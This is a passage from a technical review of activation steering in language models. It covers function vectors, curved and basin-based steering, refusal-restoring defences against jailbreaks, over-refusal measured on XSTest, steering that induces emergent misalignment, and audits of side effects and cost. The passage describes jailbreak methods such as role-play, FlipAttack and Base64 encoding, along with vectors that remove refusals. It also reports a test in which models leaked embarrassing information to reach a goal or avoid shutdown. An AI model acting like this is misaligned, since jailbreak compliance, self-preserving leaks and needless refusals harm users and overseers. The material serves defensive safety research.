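In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with an edit that passes the third test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The edit, which had rank 16, flipped this bit in the hidden state of a written token but left the token itself unchanged.

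If the model uses the edited value, it should apply the next move to that value. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the model was computing from the edited value rather than repeating a fixed answer supplied by the edit.

They then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks such as translation. A function vector is an average of the outputs of selected attention heads, recorded on prompts with worked examples. The tests used prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Shih and colleagues compared five interventions on the last token of the prompt:

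1. Replace its hidden state with the one from the correctly ordered prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer.
2. Make this replacement at the chosen layer only.
3. Add the function vector at its tuned strength.
4. Add the function vector at the length of the natural difference between the two prompts' states.
5. Add other vectors with the same length as the tuned function vector.

The table shows how much each intervention increased the model's preference for the right answer, as a fraction of the increase from replacing the state at all remaining layers. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish.

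| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct state, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Other vectors, tuned length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural length they had almost no effect, so they did not work by recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. In Llama, only the vector for the right task helped much. In Qwen, three comparison vectors, including one made for another task, worked better than the function vector, and only the random vector was much weaker.

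The evidence covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. Replacing a single state may also have failed because the last token's state did not yet contain much information about the task, or because later layers still attended to the shuffled examples. Function vectors are constant, so the results may not apply to learned edits that depend on the input. PSR's activation matching, for example, did bring hidden states close to those that an instruction produces.

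### Curved paths between states

A model's natural hidden states may lie along a curve, so shifting them in a straight line can move them outside the region the model normally uses. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve was a loop.

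On a circle of radius one, the midpoint of the straight line from (1,0) to (0,1) is (0.5,0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre, while the midpoint of the arc is about (0.71,0.71), which is still at distance one. In Llama, moving along the fitted curve shifted the predicted answer through the days of the week in order, while the straight path often made it jump between non-adjacent days. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved paths kept the output probabilities about 2.8 times closer to those the model normally produces.

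Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of output probabilities and searching for hidden states that would produce it. These states followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. This supports the claim that the model uses the curve, although the search covered only the directions in which the recorded states vary most.

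Both kinds of path start and end at the same states, so the advantage exists only at intermediate strengths. The method also needs a concept whose values have a known arrangement, such as the days of the week, so it doesn't apply to an instruction like "answer formally".

### Basins and the size of an edit

Later layers may partly undo small shifts in hidden states. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states along circles and measured how strongly the next few layers spread neighbouring points apart. Natural states lay in basins, regions where the layers spread points relatively little, separated by ridges of stronger spreading. Artificial states with the same average and covariance as natural ones usually shared a single basin. As they passed through more layers, the artificial states behaved more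 like natural ones, which suggests that the layers correct errors.

On this account, steering works when it moves a state over a ridge into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues moved only the state of an answer's first token into a basin associated with refusal. Llama 3 8B Instruct then refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the states of the following tokens also entered the refusal basin.

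The best distance therefore depends on where a state starts. To steer Llama from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues set the strength for each token so that its state landed at the lowest point of the next basin. On web text unlike the tuning data, the model's top choice was a non-Chinese token in 18.7% of cases with the untuned vector, 8.2% with the best fixed strength, 6.6% with the basin method, and 3.9% when they picked the best strength for each token by checking the output. The basins are of some practical use, but most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from tuning one fixed strength.

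Error correction might also explain why function vectors failed at natural length, if these small shifts stayed within the same basin. It does not explain as easily why copying the correct state at one layer failed, because that state came from an ordinary run of the model.

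## Uses in safety, 2024–2026

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a prompt that disguises the request as fiction, code or role-play (a jailbreak) can often get around this training. A steering vector can restore the refusals. It is the difference between the mean hidden states of prompts the model refused and prompts it answered.

A practical safety edit has to depend on the input, because a fixed vector strong enough to stop jailbreaks also makes the model refuse harmless requests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added such a vector to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which then resisted every jailbreak in their tests. But it answered only 4% of the prompts in XSTest, down from 92.4% without the vector. XSTest is a set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

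### AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer changes h to h + λMh, where λ is a strength and M is a d × d matrix. M should send harmful prompts towards refusal and turn harmless ones into nearly zero. Sheng and colleagues compute it for each edited layer in four steps:

1. Compute a refusal vector r from harmful prompts, as a difference in means.
2. Record the last token's state for more than 14,000 harmless prompts, and find the directions in which these states have the smallest components. These are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues, where the columns of H are the harmless states.
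3. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a state that lies along those directions.
4. Record the states for 2,000 harmful prompts, and use regression to find a matrix N that makes NPh as close as possible to r for each of them, with a penalty on large values. M is the product NP.

Suppose the harmless states are (5,0) and (−2,0). Both have zero as their second entry, so P keeps only that entry. A harmful prompt has the state (1,2), which P turns into (0,2), and r is (3,0). Without the penalty, the regression learns to produce r from (0,2) by multiplying the second entry by 1.5 and putting the result in the first. With λ = 1, adding r to the harmful state gives (4,2). The harmless states don't change, because P maps them to (0,0).

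The null space of the harmless states is the set of directions in which they have no component. An edit that reads only from this space leaves every recorded harmless state unchanged. Real harmless states probably have some component in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

Every harmful prompt has the same target r in the regression, so the output of M is always a multiple of r. The edited hidden state is therefore h + λ(w·h)r for some vector w. Like CLAS, this adds a single direction with a strength computed from h, but it omits the constant.

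The table gives three percentages: the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, the share of XSTest prompts answered, and the accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.

| Model and edit | Jailbreak success | XSTest answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 52 | 92 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed vector | 0 | 4 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 8 | 91 | 84 |
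| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 79 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 0 | 72 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 3 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 75 | 82 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed vector | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 2 | 79 | 79 |

AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as the fixed vector and did little damage to performance. CAST, which applies its vector only above a similarity threshold, scored zero on GSM8K with all three models, apparently because it misclassified mathematics as harmful content. With AlphaSteer, Qwen's score fell only from 95% to 91% when Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the harmless prompts, and Llama's stayed at 84%.

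With a nonlinear two-layer network in place of the regression, Llama resisted slightly more jailbreaks (93% instead of 92%) but answered fewer of the XSTest prompts (only 64%). Sheng and colleagues suspect that the network overfit.

Some attacks are very sensitive to the strength λ. One variant of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by flipping its characters or words, succeeded 98% of the time at λ = 0.4 but only 1% of the time at λ = 0.5. A developer who tuned λ on weaker attacks could easily set it too low to block this one.

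Other researchers have had less success with AlphaSteer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared it with their logistic gate on reducing toxic text rather than resisting jailbreaks. AlphaSteer fell furthest behind on Qwen 2.5 7B, a model on which it had done very well in the original tests. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found in *Constitutional Adapters* that it did not consistently improve on a fixed refusal vector with a carefully chosen strength.

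### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a model in its usual character, whereas a refusal edit has to recognise harmful requests. They recorded models' hidden states as the models answered questions as themselves and as they played 275 roles, such as a jester or a ghost. They then subtracted the average hidden state for the role-play answers from the average for the normal answers to get a direction v, the Assistant Axis.

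Some jailbreaks work by giving the model another character. Models also drifted along the axis without any attack, in simulated therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. They stayed in their normal range during coding and writing tasks.

Activation capping sets a minimum value τ for the projection onto v, which has length one:

h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

With v = (1,0) and τ = 4, the state (1,3) becomes (4,3), while (6,3) stays the same. The formula equals h + ReLU(τ − v·h)v, so capping is a PSR edit whose gate and threshold come from recorded states instead of training. DIAL's first step has the same form.

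Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded answers. They describe this value as close to the average for normal Assistant answers. If so, capping must also change many states in ordinary use. They applied capping to every token in eight of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character. Scores for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The unedited models had given harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of such prompts, so the capped models still answered roughly a quarter to a third harmfully. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

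In one simulated conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user who hinted at suicide. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised the signs of distress and suggested that the user contact other people. They present a few such cases, which illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds fitted to English for Qwen3-32B do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal states lie below the English threshold, capping changes them even when nothing is wrong. If they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

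### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja wanted one edit to cover both misuse by users and misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that no user asked for. They first trained edits on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the edits worked poorly against new jailbreaks. They then turned to Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the constitution's principles, without any jailbreaks or harmful requests.

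They trained two kinds of edit on these texts with the next-token loss. One is the PSR formula, a gated vector in each of the 32 layers of Qwen3.5-4B, with 163,872 parameters in total. The other is a rank-4 LoRA in eight attention layers, with 212,992 parameters.

Training on synthetic texts also teaches a model their style and format. To remove this part, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second edit on similar texts about careful work that say nothing about values, and subtracted it:

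h + α(f_C(h) − f_K(h)).

Here f_C is the change made by the constitution edit and f_K is the change made by the control edit. For the gated vectors, subtracting the parameters instead would be wrong because, if both gates had the same weights and threshold, the result would be a gate that is always zero, even if the edits wrote in different directions.

They trained the edits on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B and used them unchanged on the chat version. The table gives the unedited chat model's rates in percent, then the change in percentage points under each defence. For the trained edits, the changes are averages over three training runs. "Leaking" is the share of simulated office tasks in which the model leaked embarrassing information to reach a goal or avoid shutdown.

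| Defence | Single-prompt jailbreaks | Multi-turn jailbreaks | Leaking | Coding | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 97 | 39 | 46 | 78 |
| Safety prompt | −22 | −4 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Fixed refusal vector | −24 | −8 | −31 | −2 | −1 |
| Control edit alone, gated vectors | +22 | −4 | −24 | −8 | −33 |
| Constitution minus control, gated vectors | −23 | −30 | −37 | −8 | −13 |
| Constitution minus control, LoRA | −31 | −30 | −37 | −21 | −14 |

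The subtracted edits were most useful against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacking model adapts its messages over a conversation, but about two thirds of these attacks still succeeded. The gated vectors and the LoRA defended about equally well against them, but the LoRA damaged coding ability much more.

The leaking result is harder to interpret because the test counts a leak only if the model makes the corresponding tool call, and several edits made the model worse at calling tools. The gated control edit, which contains no lessons about values, reduced leaking by 24 points and tool use by 33. Some of the apparent improvement in alignment may therefore reflect a reduced ability to call tools. That can't explain all of the improvement, since the fixed refusal vector reduced leaking by 31 points with almost no loss in tool use.

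Over-refusal also rose. The unedited model refused 5% of the XSTest prompts, counting partial refusals as half. The fixed vector raised this to 15%, the subtracted LoRA to 24% and the subtracted gated vectors to 26%. Results varied widely between training runs. Against Crescendo, one of the two multi-turn attacks, the gated vectors lowered the attack's success rate by 4 percentage points in one run and by 28 in another.

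The edits worked better than prompting on long inputs. Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens from a book about horses between the safety prompt and a jailbreak. The prompt's protection weakened as the gap grew, until the model did worse with the prompt than without it. The edits, which act on every token, remained effective.

The gated vectors learned directions nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, so training did not simply rediscover it. Effects were smaller and less consistent in models from three other families, all with at most 8 billion parameters. The study did not test attacks designed with full knowledge of the edit. AlphaSteer has been tested against one such attack, on Llama, and resisted it in 95.5% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the fixed vector.

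### RefusalGuard

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when its purpose is harmless. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tried to prevent this by training LoReFT edits that stay out of the directions involved in refusal. They first extract a small set of these directions from the original model at each edited layer. Then they add a penalty to the task loss:

λ · |Q(h′ − h)|²,

where h′ is the edited state and Q keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. If the second axis is the only refusal direction, the change (2,0.5) adds 0.25λ to the loss, and the change (2,0) adds nothing.

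AlphaSteer restricts which parts of the hidden state an edit can depend on, whereas RefusalGuard penalizes edits that change the hidden state along the refusal directions. The penalty discourages these changes but does not prevent them. Requiring the rows of LoReFT's matrix R to be perpendicular to the refusal directions would prevent them, since LoReFT changes the hidden state only along those rows. Even then, later layers could turn a permitted change into a weaker refusal.

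As a stress test, Asif and Amiri trained each method on ten harmful examples and then measured how often the model complied with other harmful requests. The table shows averages across three benchmarks. Circuit Breaker and RepBend are earlier defences that train a model to redirect or separate harmful hidden states.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K |
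|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.2 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 76.0 |
| Circuit Breaker | 26.8 | 67.5 | 23.8 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 15.0 | 65.0 | 12.3 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 2.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard kept refusals almost intact but scored 9 to 10 points lower than LoRA on GSM8K. LoReFT without the penalty lost its refusals quickly, much as LoRA did, so editing hidden states instead of weights does not by itself protect refusals.

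Another measure in the same tests raises doubts about the size of the improvement. On the DirectHarm4 benchmark, Gemma with RefusalGuard refused 97% of the requests, yet 35% of its answers received the highest harmfulness ratings. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a refusal should not count as highly harmful. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the share of highly harmful answers was 28% for RefusalGuard and 30% for RepBend, a far smaller difference than in the compliance rates.

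### When steering causes misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states can produce the same effect. They computed the vector by averaging the differences in hidden states between models fine-tuned on insecure code and the original models, then added it to the originals. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both coherent and harmful on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

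| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning that the vectors came from, but the comparison used enlarged vectors. At their original length, the vectors made only 0.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers harmful. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the vector encodes.

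Vectors with harmless purposes can also weaken safety. Cao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random vectors made models more willing to answer harmful requests, and vectors for producing JSON made jailbreaks more successful. They also cite SteeringSafety, an evaluation that tests for side effects beyond refusal. Cao and colleagues used only fixed vectors in their main experiments, so it remains unclear whether a gate would limit the damage.

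Anyone who can edit a model's activations can weaken or strengthen its safeguards. These defences therefore suit models that a developer runs on its own servers, where users can't remove or reverse the edit.

The evidence for all four defences comes from experiments on open-weight models, not from deployed products. In January 2026, "The Assistant Axis" (Lu et al.), a paper by five researchers, three of them at Anthropic, still described putting activation capping into production as an open challenge.

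## Audits of side effects, transfer and cost, 2026

The safety edits often lowered scores for mathematics, coding or tool use, but each study measured different losses, usually at a single edit strength. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, which applies the same tests to 23 methods of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and varies the strength where a method allows it. The methods include LoReFT, PSR, RePS, HyperSteer and FLAS, as well as prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

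### How SteerScope counts side effects

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's rating of concept expression, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the request and fluency, which GPT-4o mini also rates from 0 to 2
- knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, and instructions that a program can check
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones

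The other three metrics cover transfer to new languages and the effect of having fewer or different training examples.

For each side effect, SteerScope compares the steered model with the unedited one and divides the loss by the length of the scale. The combined side effect is the average of the eleven results. If fluency falls from 2 to 1.6 and nothing else changes, the result for fluency is 0.4/2, or 0.2, and the combined side effect is 0.2/11, or about 0.02.

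Most edits are tested at 14 strengths and FLAS at five, so each has a curve of concept expression against side effects. Prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning are each tested at one setting.

### More effect, more side effects

On both models, every activation edit that increased concept expression more than prompting did also had larger combined side effects than prompting. All-layer PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Stronger edits generally had larger side effects.

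No edit did better than prompting on both side effects and expression of the concept. Prompting still isn't the best choice for every purpose, because a weak edit can have fewer side effects than a prompt, and a strong edit can express the concept more fully.

The result could depend on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. If compliance with harmful requests rose from 5% to 60%, the combined side effect would increase by only 0.05, the same as if every metric got slightly worse. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws on each model no other method beat prompting on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, this share dropped to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore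 find an edit that beats prompting.

On the 2B model, some weak edits raised accuracy on MMLU, an unrelated knowledge test, but the gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the edits' direction. This suggests that the concept itself interacts with the test, since a harmless random disturbance would have had similar effects in both directions.

### Why some edits still beat prompting on AxBench

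The table shows results for the 9B model on 50 concepts with English requests. Each figure is a change from the unedited model, and the last column gives the change in the AxBench score.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | AxBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Same short instruction for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
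| All-layer PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

PSR has the highest AxBench gain even though it loses more relevance and fluency than the written prompt does. Answers without the concept score zero on AxBench, so a method can raise its score by getting the concept into more answers, even if those answers are somewhat less relevant. The AxBench score also doesn't include the other nine side effects, such as changes in mathematics performance, bias and compliance with harmful requests. PSR can therefore beat prompting on AxBench and still have larger combined side effects.

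The short instruction tells the model to include the concept even if the answer then makes no sense. Its answers expressed the concept more strongly than those from the written prompt but were far less relevant. Prompts therefore involve the same trade-off between concept strength and relevance as edits.

FLAS beat prompting in the tests by Jin and colleagues but not in this table. This is probably because SteerScope uses only 500 concepts for training, far fewer than FLAS needed to overtake prompting in those tests.

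### Learned and untrained edits

Learned edits generally offered a better balance of effect and side effects than untrained ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training adjusts an edit using feedback from the task, whereas a direction computed from recorded states is set without that feedback.

What an edit learns from also matters. ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a classifier trained on hidden states, raised the AxBench score on the 9B model by only 0.04, and a linear classifier's direction raised it by 0.21. PSR, LoReFT, RePS and FLAS, which all train on the probability of the model's output, each gained at least 0.85. However, a simpler constant vector, also trained this way on text, gained 0.36 on the 2B model but only 0.06 on the 9B model.

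AUSteer had no measurable effect on either model, perhaps because it only rescales entries of the hidden state, which did not already contain the unrelated concept.

### Transfer to other languages

Yang and colleagues trained the edits on English examples and gave the models the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each language, they measured the gain in AxBench score over the unedited model. The share retained is the average gain in the four new languages divided by the gain in English.

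| Method | English gain, 2B | Gain in new languages, 2B | Share retained, 2B | Share retained, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| All-layer PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| RePS vector | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
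| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The low shares have different causes. On the 2B model, HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly in the new languages as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. Most methods followed this pattern to some degree. With FLAS, the gain in concept expression itself fell instead, from 1.06 to 0.47. Its network computes the edit from the hidden state at every step, so it may compute the wrong edit when other languages produce unfamiliar states.

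Input dependence does not explain poor transfer in general. PSR also computes the strength of its edit from the hidden state but kept 92% of its gain on the 2B model, while the RePS vector, which is the same for every input, kept 57%.

A weak method can also retain a high share of its English gain. On the 9B model, the linear classifier's direction retained 123% in the new languages, but its English gain was only 0.21. PSR gained 1.13 in the new languages, more than four times as much as the classifier's direction.

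### How many examples an edit needs

SteerScope's full training set has 144 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Yang and colleagues also trained the methods on 6, 12, 36 and 72 examples. HyperSteer and the difference in means kept a relatively large part of their full effect with a few examples, while PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

HyperSteer trains one network on all concepts, so a few examples of each can add up to a large training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because FLAS also shares one network across concepts.

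Keeping most of a small effect is less useful than keeping part of a large one. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, these were the gains in AxBench score:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| All-layer PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| RePS vector | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.17 |
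| Difference in means | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Prompting beat every edit and needs no examples. PSR was still the best edit on both models, although it needs many examples to reach its full effect.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with five different sets of 24 examples. On the 2B model, the standard deviation of a concept's gain across sets was typically 0.12 for PSR and 0.09 for HyperSteer, or about a fifth of PSR's average gain and more than a third of HyperSteer's. A developer with little data could therefore get a noticeably better or worse edit by chance.

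### What SteerScope leaves open

Both Gemma-2 models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. In the original AxBench tests, prompting outscored LoReFT by a wider margin on the 9B model than on the 2B model, so the comparison could change again on larger models.

GPT-4o mini rates concept expression and two of the side effects, and Llama-3.1-8B judges the two refusal tests. In AxBench's own check, GPT-4o mini's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but the human raters often disagreed.

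The task also suits prompting, because the concept is easy to request in a prompt. SteerScope doesn't test the conditions in which edits have done better than prompts, such as when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions or when a very long text separates the instruction from the question.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

SteerScope's combined score can also hide changes that cancel out. If one score rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.2, their average change is zero. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by squaring each change, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives 0.2 in this example. This measure also counts improvements as side effects, so a high value shows that a model changed but not that it got worse.

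Siu and colleagues tested five methods that add or remove a direction computed from recorded states, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The edits removed refusals, reduced false statements or reduced bias. They then used 18 datasets to check for changes in other behaviours.

Scores for social behaviours, which include flattery and encouraging users to keep chatting, fell most, by up to 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so testing only reasoning would have missed the damage. Edits meant to reduce false statements also shifted the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right and up to 28% to the left. SteerScope does not measure flattery or political views.

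Siu and colleagues normally rejected edits that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary requests. Dropping this check made the edits stronger but often more than doubled the side effects. They also tried replacing the check with CAST, which edits only if the prompt resembles a chosen kind of prompt. This helped in some cases but not all. For removing refusals, CAST worked as well as dropping the check, and its side effects were close to those with the check in place.

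The gate worked poorly for bias because it opened on too many ordinary prompts. Even with the gate, an edit meant to reduce false statements made Llama-3.1-8B more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. The tests did not include PSR, LoReFT or any other edit trained on the model's output, so they don't show whether such training would reduce these effects.

### Reliability at one fixed strength

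*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one edit strength for each method in all tests, because developers are unlikely to adjust an edit for each new prompt. To pass, a method must control the behaviour, preserve general abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes.

The reported refusal results cover two kinds of fixed vector on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first test, so none passed all three. The first test is strict, requiring a high final score, a sufficient improvement and consistent results across questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a difference-in-means vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77 and still failed.

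The third test is harder to interpret. The largest drops came from Base64, an encoding that turns readable text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probability of the refusing answer fell from 0.77 to 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. A model that couldn't decode the question would score about the same with or without the vector, so the drop may not mean that the steering itself failed.

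The test can also favour weak edits, because it divides the score on the changed prompt by the score on the original one. The only combination that passed, Gemma-7B with a difference in means, scored 0.48 under Base64, no better than the others. It passed because its original score was only 0.58, so it kept 83%, while Llama-2-7B-Chat kept 66%. SteerScope's language test avoids this problem by first subtracting the unedited model's score in the same language.

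### Five kinds of cost

An edit that uses little of one resource can use a lot of another. The table combines measurements from several studies, with a dash where a measurement is missing.

| Edit | Trained parameters | Training examples | Tuning time | Added time per generated token | Can be merged into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors, strength found by search | 1 (the strength) | 50–200 labelled prompts | 60 minutes | About 0 | Yes, as biases |
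| CLAS | 100,380 | 50–200 labelled prompts and 20 answers | 3 minutes | – | No |
| All-layer PSR | 119,834 | 144 | – | – | No |
| LoReFT | About 262,000 | 1,000 | 18 minutes | About 0.2 ms | No |
| HyperSteer | 2.62 billion | Over 1 million | 102 GPU-hours | About 0 | Only one vector at a time |
| FLAS | 97.6 million | Over 1 million | – | 17.7 ms | No |

The parameter counts for PSR, HyperSteer and FLAS, and all the speeds except LoReFT's, are for Gemma-2-2B. The tuning times are for Qwen2.5-7B for fixed vectors and CLAS, and for Gemma-2-9B for HyperSteer. The LoReFT figures come from 7-billion-parameter Llama models, and its speed is for a different edit, which added 0.05 seconds to a 256-token answer.

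The first two rows show that an edit with few parameters can still be slow to tune, because a search has to generate and grade answers at every strength. CLAS needs only one forward and one backward pass per training example. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, the gap was even wider on Llama-3.1-70B, where the search took almost three hours and CLAS took less than four minutes.

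Parameter counts are also a poor guide to speed. Jin and colleagues timed HyperSteer and FLAS with Gemma-2-2B on one A100 GPU:

| Method | Processing the prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.0 ms | 34.1 ms |
| HyperSteer | 124.1 ms | 34.8 ms |
| FLAS | 55.1 ms | 51.8 ms |

HyperSteer runs its much larger network once, before the answer begins, while FLAS runs its network three times for every token. By these figures, a 128-token answer takes 4.4 seconds without an edit, 4.6 seconds with HyperSteer and 6.7 seconds with FLAS. FLAS is faster than HyperSteer only for answers of four tokens or fewer.

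Arithmetic alone doesn't fully explain FLAS's delay either. Generation took 52% longer, although three passes through its network use about 293 million parameters per token, roughly 11% of the size of Gemma-2-2B. Jin and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed and expect the delay to fall to 25–30% with optimisation. PSR is much smaller, but it makes 26 edits per token in Gemma-2-2B, one in each layer. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured how long PSR's edits take.

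Merging an edit into the weights removes the delay. Constant vectors and LoRA can be merged, but CLAS and LoReFT can't, because they edit the residual stream, which has no weights to merge them into. PSR and FLAS can't be merged either, because no fixed matrix and bias can reproduce PSR's ReLU or FLAS's nonlinear network.
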